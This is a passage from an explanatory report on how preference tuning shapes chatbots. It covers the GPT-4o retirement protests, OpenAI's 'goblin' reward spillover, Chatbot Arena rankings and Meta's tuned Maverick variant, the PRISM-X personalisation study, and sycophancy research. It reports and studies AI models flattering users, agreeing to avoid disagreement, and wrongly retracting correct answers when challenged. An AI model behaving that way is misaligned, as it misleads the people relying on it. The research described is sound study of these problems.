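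*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both. One creative professional called the loss "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to having no say. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

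It would therefore be unfair to treat the whole protest as a demand for flattery. A writer who has spent months learning how to get useful drafts from a model loses something when it disappears, even if its successor is more accurate. Wu used a language model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found complaints about whether the replacements were adequate and how OpenAI made its decisions, as well as posts about relationships with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, disputes a common explanation for the backlash, that the newer models were less empathetic. They may have differed in some other way that users experienced as a loss of empathy.

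Some users, though, missed the quality OpenAI had set out to reduce. Wu notes that the company presented less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5, but a person who relied on GPT-4o for comfort could see the same change as losing the feature they valued most. No single default could satisfy both that person and someone who had complained in April about being called a genius.

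OpenAI responded by making its models warmer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Users could soon choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". According to OpenAI (2026), feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o directly influenced the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

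The company then kept adjusting the tone. The entries below come from its release notes, except the one for 5 May, which is from Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change to the default style |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
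| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends, less overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More personalised, with fewer gratuitous emojis |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |

The February update, released less than three weeks after January's, seems almost to correct it. OpenAI may have been responding to complaints from different groups, or settling on a tone that is conversational in some situations and measured in others. Either way, a user who liked ChatGPT's manner in January had little reason to expect it to be the same in June. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.5 Instant was more direct while keeping the "warmth and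 personality" that people enjoy, which is an attempt to satisfy both users who want directness and users who want warmth.

### How many people were protesting

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Business customers could keep using it inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some people tried to recreate it at home by training models on its answers.

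OpenAI justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this at about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, it would be about 800,000. The company did not say which it meant.

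The percentage also understates the demand, because most people could not choose GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers had the menu for selecting models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with a choice. Some subscribers who mildly preferred GPT-4o also probably didn't bother to switch from the newer default.

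There were almost certainly far fewer protesters than daily users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, or about four posts each. At that rate, Wu's 61,846 posts would have come from roughly 16,000 accounts, and the true number may be lower because committed campaigners had eight months to post. Wu excluded replies and included other languages, so this is only a rough guide. But many people who missed GPT-4o will never have posted about it, and the number of protesters doesn't show how much they lost.

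A blind comparison suggests that most people didn't share the protesters' preference, at least for short conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann had participants discuss economic decisions with either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Participants found GPT-5.2 more useful and enjoyable, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot for a later task. They also slightly disliked versions prompted to be more sycophantic, so HH's success in April doesn't mean that users always prefer more flattery. We can't infer much from either result about someone who had talked to GPT-4o every evening for a year.

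OpenAI has since given people longer to adjust. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep its predecessor for three months. This eases the disruption, but anyone who preferred the older model's behaviour still loses it when that period ends.

### How a personality spread to people who hadn't chosen it

Selectable personalities seem to offer a way out of the conflict, since people who want warmth can have it without imposing it on everyone else. This works only if training for one personality doesn't affect the model's behavior outside it, and OpenAI found a case in which it did.

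After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning goblins and gremlins asked for the investigation to cover those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one in March 2026.

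This time OpenAI traced much of the habit to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin". On average, the word therefore appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in other responses. The personality's instructions were to use playful language, which explains part of the difference.

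The company then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The creatures were common in answers that the reward scored as suitably nerdy, much as goodbyes were common in the messages that Meta's users gave hearts, so the company rewarded them without intending to.

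OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be Nerdy. But as training continued, mentions of goblins also rose without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 78 to 156 in a given number of Nerdy answers, they might rise from 1 to almost 2 in the same number of other answers. Most users would still rarely have seen a goblin mentioned.

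OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own answers in later supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to repeat the rewarded quirks they contained. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after OpenAI had retired the personality. This is good evidence that the habit could outlast the setting that encouraged it, though OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward.

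OpenAI doesn't say that it learned this reward from human ratings, so the goblins are not direct evidence about preference fine-tuning. They show how the effects of a reward for style can spread, and the effects of a reward based on people's preferences could spread in the same way. Those effects could be much harder to find than mentions of goblins, which are easy to search for. For example, training for a "friendly" personality might make the default model slightly more likely to agree with people, and users who had chosen "candid" might be affected too.

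## Public votes as a test: Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

OpenAI chose its April 2025 update partly on the results of its own A/B test, which nobody outside the company could repeat. Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, seemed to offer an outside check. Since April 2023, anyone has been able to use it to compare assistants from different companies. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Arena (2026) reports a monthly audience of more than 10 million people and a total of over 82 million votes. Developers quote its rankings when they launch models, and in April 2025 Meta quoted a score for a model it had not released.

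### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain, the site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes together, so a model gets more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. It can also rank two models that have never met, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them. The published scores use a scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Leaving ties aside, a model with a lead of $d$ points should win this share of votes:

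$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another in Chatbot Arena is expected to win 64 per cent of the votes between them. A 20-point lead corresponds to 53 per cent, an advantage few users would notice. The scores only rank models relative to each other, so they don't show whether voters found either answer acceptable.

Chatbot Arena's design avoids several weaknesses of the developers' own studies. Voters judge answers to their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's raters judged answers to other people's. Voters don't know which company's model wrote which answer, and the organisation that collects the votes doesn't build the leading models. The prompts are also varied. When Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, the largest topic accounted for only 1 per cent of prompts.

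Chiang and colleagues expected most Chatbot Arena voters to be hobbyists and researchers, who may want different things from an office worker using ChatGPT. Conversations in their data averaged 1.3 turns, so people usually voted after one answer, too early to learn whether they would tire of a model's compliments after a week.

### The Maverick that Meta didn't release

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta said in its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's materials described that version as "optimized for conversationality" and different from the one the public could use.

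After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, a user asks what time it is and gets bold text, emojis and several bulleted options.

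The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth when the site adjusted for length and formatting. A week after the launch, the released version ranked 32nd. The 30-place gap exaggerates the difference, because many models had similar scores. The released model was also fairly capable by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index that combines many benchmarks.

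LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site promised to tighten its policies, which The Verge noted Meta had not explicitly broken. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

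People who saw the experimental version's answers did like them, and some may have enjoyed the emojis. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a model that voters liked much less. Meta hasn't published how it trained the experimental version, so it is unclear from this case how much of the difference came from preference fine-tuning.

### Private tests and unequal access

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They analysed 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants before launching Llama 4, and Google had tested 10, based on a sample of live comparisons they collected between January and March 2025. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

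A developer that tests many variants can publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage this gives, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the effect depends on how widely the researchers assumed the variants' scores would spread. This is correct, because a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and half that spread would give half the gain. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

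LMArena's estimate accounts only for luck. If 50 variants are equally good, the one with the highest score has probably been lucky, and new votes will bring its score down. But variants with different training can differ in how much voters like them, and a developer that picks the most popular one keeps that advantage as more votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. OpenAI chose HH in the same way, as the most popular of several candidates with its test users.

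Singh and colleagues tested both situations on the live site. Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so LMArena is right that chance can explain the gap. But chance can therefore also move a model several places. Two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A gap of that size predicts that the higher-scoring variant would beat the other only 55 per cent of the time.

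The study also objects to unequal access to data. A developer that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt the site sends to that model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers can request only a fifth of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, compared with 29.7 per cent for 83 open-weight models combined. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent, not the 8.8 per cent it said the study implied. The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as open. The study counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 per cent, and adding them to the open-weight models gives 38.6 per cent.

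Past prompts help a developer prepare for future ones, since 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model three times, varying only how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

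| Share of training data from the site | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena points out that a language model judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have responded as strongly. But Arena-Hard rankings usually follow Chatbot Arena's closely, so some gain with voters is likely.

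LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The new votes would correct for luck, but not for the developer choosing the variant that best suits voters' tastes. LMArena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with its second-place ranking of the experimental Maverick.

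### Adjusting for length and formatting

The site had begun to separate style from content in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They measure the difference in length relative to the total:

$$z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

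A 20-token difference gives a $z$ of about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. A regression on all the votes then estimates the models' scores and the features' weights together.

Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

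In a later analysis, Arena also adjusted its ranking for emojis and tone, using a language model to classify how positive each answer sounded. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, equivalent to a 100-point lead. Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose. When Meta trained its models to earn hearts, they also became more cheerful, so two quite different groups of users seem to reward a cheerful tone.

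These adjustments are estimated from votes, not from experiments that changed an answer's style while keeping its content the same. They may remove credit for useful detail, and they do not account for unmeasured features such as flattery or unwarranted confidence. The experimental Maverick still ranked fifth after the adjustment for length and formatting, far above the released version's 32nd place. Either much of its appeal came from features the adjustment did not cover, or its answers were also better in substance.

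### Whether voters notice errors

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by asking graduate students to rejudge 160 comparisons from each of two model pairings without knowing the models' names. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

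In both pairings, the voters and the students preferred the same model, but the students preferred it more strongly:

| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against | Voters | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo was far stronger than either opponent, so these pairings were easy to judge. If voters overlook errors as often when two models are closely matched, the model with better-presented answers could beat the more accurate one.

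Surge AI gives a harsher assessment. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them, including one for a response that made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The company has a commercial interest in showing that free public votes are worse than paid ratings. Disagreement also doesn't always mean the voter was wrong, since many prompts have no single right answer. Without knowing how Surge chose the votes, we can't treat 52 per cent as an error rate for the site.

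A controlled experiment presented in 2025 supports the narrower point that polish can hide mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji added flaws to answers, then had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Readers can see at a glance that an answer is short, but they have to know or look up the facts to notice that it is false.

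### What a high rank says about an assistant

A large lead on Chatbot Arena is good evidence that the site's users prefer a model's answers when they first read them. It is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, and it doesn't show whether they left anyone better off later. Voters also judge only the model, not the rest of a product such as ChatGPT. Buyers should check that the ranked version is the one they will get.

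A better rank also doesn't mean that more people are satisfied. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose when the researchers followed the same voters over time. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often as before.

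The average model in August 2024 would be expected to beat the average model from May 2023 in 78 per cent of votes, a lead of about 220 points. But over the same period, "both are bad" votes went from 19.4 to 20.6 per cent of the total. Voters' standards apparently rose about as fast as the models improved. A developer can therefore make a large gain in the rankings and still disappoint people as often as before.

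The site's independence also needs more scrutiny than it did in 2023. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and promised to stay neutral, but it now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. That doesn't show that the rankings favour customers, but it gives outsiders more reason to want access to the votes.

Even perfectly accurate votes would not show which stage of training made a model popular. Meta trained its released Llama 4 models from a new base model, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a light round of DPO, and voters saw only the combined result. Singh and colleagues more than doubled their model's win rate on Arena-Hard by changing only the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Someone comparing its answers before and after could easily have credited the improvement to human feedback.

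## People who returned to judge models trained on their own ratings

Researchers rarely ask the people whose judgements were used to tune a model whether the tuned model suits them better. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, for example, vote on models that companies have tuned on other people's judgements. In the PRISM-X experiment of September 2025, Kirk and colleagues returned to people who had rated chatbots' answers almost two years earlier, in 2023, and had them compare models trained on those ratings with models that were not.

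### The 2023 ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Participants first described how an AI model should behave and rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

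Unlike InstructGPT's raters, these people were given no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They produced 68,371 ratings, about 46 each. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings, but longer answers still scored somewhat higher, as did answers that ended with a question.

People also disagreed widely in their ratings. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a person's favourite when shown beside three others picked at random. Choosing a model by the ratings of 100 white Americans tended to serve other Americans worse than choosing by the ratings of a representative sample of 100. Disagreement on this scale is the main argument for tuning a model to each person.

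### Four models without names

About 35 per cent of the original group, 530 people, came back. They were born in 52 countries, though 42 per cent came from Britain or the United States. Their habits had changed a great deal: 5 per cent had used language models daily in 2023, and 32 per cent did so by 2025. Each of them met four models without knowing which was which:

- the generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters and which Meta had already preference-tuned
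- the pooled model, made by tuning the generic model with DPO on everyone's 2023 ratings
- the individual model, tuned on the same ratings but with a component specific to each person
- the prompted model, a Llama model with no further tuning that received a description of the person before the conversation

The individual component consists of ten "soft tokens" placed in front of the conversation. These are lists of numbers that take the place of words and that training adjusts directly. Learning a separate set for each person from 46 ratings would be difficult, so the researchers built everyone's tokens from ten shared components:

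$$e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{ik} V_k$$

Here $e_i$ is the set of tokens for person $i$, the $V_k$ are components learned from all participants, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of component $k$ for that person. One person's version of the model therefore differs from another's by only ten numbers. Half of the training objective used these personal tokens, and the other half used a generic set shared by everyone.

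The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four versions of the prompted model, which combined one of two model sizes (8 or 70 billion parameters) with one of two descriptions of the participant. The shorter description contained basic facts such as age, gender and employment. The longer one added the participant's written wishes and a profile that GPT-4o had compiled from their 2023 data.

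The experiment had four rounds, three on the topics used in 2023 and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants typed one message, saw four models' answers side by side in random positions and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated the conversations, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10.

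### Which models people preferred

| | Generic | Pooled | Individual | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice after one answer | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Estimated chance of ranking above the generic model after the conversation | – | 58% | 59% | 43% |
| Rating out of 100, relative to generic | – | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | – | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

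Random picks would have given each model 25 per cent of first choices. The two tuned models did better than the generic one on every measure in the table, and their advantage was about as large on emotional wellbeing, which was not one of the set topics in the 2023 study. The ratings evidently reflected something more lasting than people's mood on the day.

The 5.8-point rating advantage is modest compared with the variation in one person's ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 22 points even after accounting for the model and the topic. Meta had already tuned the generic model, which helps explain the contrast with InstructGPT's 85 per cent win rate over GPT-3. A larger model might gain more or less from the same ratings.

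The payment figures are weaker evidence than the choices. The researchers explained rules under which an honest bid was the best strategy, but nobody received a subscription, and nearly a fifth of the bids were zero. The individual model's premium was $0.43, about a seventh of the average bid.

People's stated preferences also matched their behaviour poorly. Participants bid most for their highest-rated model 72 per cent of the time, but they wrote first, or most, to their stated favourite only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. The researchers had told participants to try every model, so their attention partly reflected the instructions. Even so, a developer that treated activity as a sign of preference would often have picked the wrong favourite.

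### How little individual tuning added

The pooled model achieved about two-thirds of the individual model's gain in first choices and about three-quarters of its gain in ratings and payments. After full conversations, participants ranked the individual model above the pooled one an estimated 51 per cent of the time, plus or minus 2 points.

Even the individual model's lead of 1.5 points in ratings depends on how one handles technical errors, which interrupted nearly 7 per cent of conversations and affected the pooled model most. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for these errors statistically. In their robustness checks, the lead falls to 0.7 points when they drop every round that contained an error, and to 0.4 when they drop every participant who saw one. Chance could easily produce gaps that small. The lead in first choices is also borderline, since a gap of that size would arise by chance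 about one time in twenty.

One explanation is that people want much the same things from a short answer. Another is that ten numbers learned from 46 ratings cannot describe a person's taste. A third, suggested by the researchers, is that the pooled model may already have suited the participants because it had learned which answers people like on which subjects, and participants may have returned to the subjects they had raised in 2023. PRISM-X can't separate these explanations, partly because nobody outside the original 1,500 participants judged the models.

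Some evidence suggests that individual taste matters more than the PRISM-X result implies. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how much voters value accuracy, length, tables and other features, and how widely their tastes differ. It then simulates a service that collects answers from ten models and shows the user the best one. If the service knew only the prompt, its choice would beat the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the set, 54 per cent of the time. If it also knew the user's tastes, the figure would rise to 65 per cent.

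However, no user saw these choices. The same estimates of taste selected the answers and scored them, so any error in the estimates could inflate the win rate. The win rate also fell to 53 per cent under more realistic conditions, in which the service had to learn a user's tastes from 40 earlier votes and assign one model before seeing any answers. The two studies are compatible if people's tastes differ but a small model with ten adjustable numbers offers too little variety to satisfy them.

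### Why the personal prompt did badly

The prompted model did worse than the generic one, which received no personal information. The prompted model's first answers were the shortest, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the generic model. Adjusting for length removed its disadvantage in first choices. The 70-billion-parameter versions were rated 6 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

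Fradkin and colleagues predict the opposite result for a different kind of prompt. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro what a user liked in an answer, and estimated that the new answers would beat its ordinary ones 68 per cent of the time. A model can act directly on an instruction to use fewer tables, but being told that someone is 58 and retired gives it little guidance on how to answer.

Commercial assistants often have to infer a user's preferences from past conversations. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested this with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People judged the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6 per cent of cases. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that personal information usually makes answers worse. One problem was that models over-generalised, such as by concluding from a single translation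 request that the user was learning French.

### What tuning changed in the answers

All the models in PRISM-X had instructions to answer in around 50 words, but the tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, about 50 characters more than the generic model's. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits, including specificity, relationship-seeking and sycophancy. Specificity meant concrete detail suited to the user, and relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. Sycophancy included avoiding disagreement.

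The table compares the two tuned models with the other two. The third column shows how each feature related to ratings with the other features, including length, held constant. Multiplying the second and third columns gives a rough estimate of each feature's contribution.

| Feature | Increase with tuning | Associated change in rating | Rough contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 points | +4.88 per point | 2.2 |
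| Length | +297 characters per conversation | +0.64 per 100 characters | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 points | +2.25 per point | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 points | +1.11 per point | 0.7 |

These contributions add up to about 6 points, close to the roughly 7-point gap in average rating between the tuned models and the other two. On this estimate, people liked the tuned models mostly because they gave fuller and more concrete answers, while sycophancy and relationship-seeking accounted for about 30% of the explained gain. The tuned models were also slightly less willing to take a position, but this had no clear relation to ratings.

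The increases over the generic model alone must be smaller than the table shows, because the comparison group includes the prompted model, which scored lowest on all three traits. The relation to ratings is also only a correlation, since nobody varied flattery while keeping the rest of an answer the same, and a user who is enjoying a conversation may draw friendlier replies from the model. The researchers validated the trait scores by running the grader again, which tests its consistency but not whether people would agree with its scores. The grader scored how concrete an answer was, not whether it was true, so an invented detail could count as specificity.

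Length accounts for much of the tuned models' advantage. In the next table, a model with odds of 1 did no better than the generic one.

| Measure, relative to generic | Pooled | Pooled, adjusted for length | Individual | Individual, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the first choice | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
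| Rating | +4.3 | +2.5 | +5.8 | +3.3 |

The adjustment removes the pooled model's advantage in first choices and just over 40 per cent of both models' gains in ratings. Kirk and colleagues interpret the individual model's remaining advantage as a sign that it learned more about people than that they like longer text. The rankings provide little support for this interpretation, because the two tuned models have the same odds of being ranked first after the adjustment.

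All these judgements come from a single session averaging 52 minutes, too short to show whether people would tire of a model's friendliness or whether its flattery would harm them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot with no personal information, one with summaries of the earlier conversations, or one with a profile drawn from a questionnaire. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. The researchers personalised the chatbots with prompts rather than individual tuning, but the result suggests that familiarity alone can change opinions formed in a first session.

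### What people had asked for

At the end of PRISM-X, the researchers showed participants the instructions for AI behaviour that each had written in 2023. Ninety-two per cent agreed that the text still represented their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, but the edits also suggest that preferences had changed little. Fewer than half of participants changed anything when invited to, and most changes were small. When the researchers grouped the preferences by theme, only the wish for guidance adapted to the individual had become significantly more common, rising from 42 to 50 per cent of people.

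The qualities people consistently say they want do not necessarily predict how they rate answers. In the 2023 survey, participants rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as highly important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. But Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found only weak correlations between how important people rated a quality in the survey and how important they rated it when explaining why they had chosen a particular answer. Some of this mismatch is reasonable, since someone who cares a lot about safety may not need to consider it when choosing between two recipes.

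The mismatch still matters for training, because tuning on participants' ratings produced somewhat more sycophantic models even though factuality was among the most common themes in their written instructions. Both sources are imperfect measures of what people want, since people leave things they would enjoy in practice out of their instructions and can give high ratings to responses with qualities they would not have asked for.

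Participants also found it more acceptable for an assistant to learn about them from their written wishes or their ratings of answers (an average of 74 out of 100) than to infer their preferences from chat history, demographics, psychological traits or physical reactions (an average of 53). They found reading facial expressions or eye movements through a camera the least acceptable. This favours training on ratings that people give deliberately over training on their behaviour, regardless of which method produces better answers.

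### Simulated users as stand-ins

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often test personalisation on language models that play users. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, description of their values and written wishes. In one version the simulated user ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations, and in the other it did so after holding its own.

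Both versions of the simulated user got the broad order right, with the tuned models first and the prompted model last, although the version that read real conversations put the pooled model above the individual one. They were much worse at predicting each participant's favourite model. The version that read real conversations was right 40 per cent of the time and the version that held its own conversations was right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their first-ranked model 69 per cent of the time, so even a good simulation could not be expected to reach 100 per cent.

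A simulation can get the averages right without predicting individual preferences. If most people like longer and more concrete answers, a simulated user that favours them will rank the models correctly overall, whichever person it is meant to represent. Simulated users that held their own conversations also showed a serious position bias. They ranked the model in the first position best 45 per cent of the time and the one in the last position best 7 per cent of the time, while real participants ranked the model in each position best between 23 and 29 per cent of the time. Random ordering cancels this bias in the averages, but the bias still makes predictions for each person less accurate.

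Simulated users also tended to raise safer policy topics, such as universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Simulated users praised and agreed with the models far more than people did. The tuned models' next reply tended to be slightly more sycophantic after a real user became more agreeable, but less sycophantic after a simulated user did. A developer that tested only with simulated users could therefore miss flattery that builds up in real conversations.

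Other comparisons have also found differences between simulated and real users. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports that an experiment on learning people's writing preferences gave very different results when real participants replaced GPT-4o. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) studied AI agents carrying out tasks for users. On the hardest tasks, the agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 31 per cent of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, they succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users and 39 per cent with Americans. Language models are also unreliable judges of personalisation. Zhang and colleagues found that they widely rated personalised answers as better when people did not. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and newer simulators are trained on real users' behaviour instead of relying on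 a written description, so they may predict individuals better than the one in PRISM-X did.

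## Why liking an answer can teach a model to agree

Tuning on the PRISM-X ratings made models slightly more sycophantic, which can happen even if nobody intends to reward flattery. If people choose agreeable answers a little more often than equally good disagreeable ones, a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement a little higher, and further training can make the assistant agree habitually. Researchers have measured each of these steps, and their results are more mixed than the common claim that RLHF makes models sycophantic suggests.

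### Five assistants in 2023

Much of the later work starts from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat on four tasks:

- Commenting on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution. The comments were more positive if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative if the user disliked it.
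- Answering a question and then facing the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.
- Answering a question after the user had tentatively suggested an answer. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.
- Analysing a famous poem that the user had credited to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the real poet when asked.

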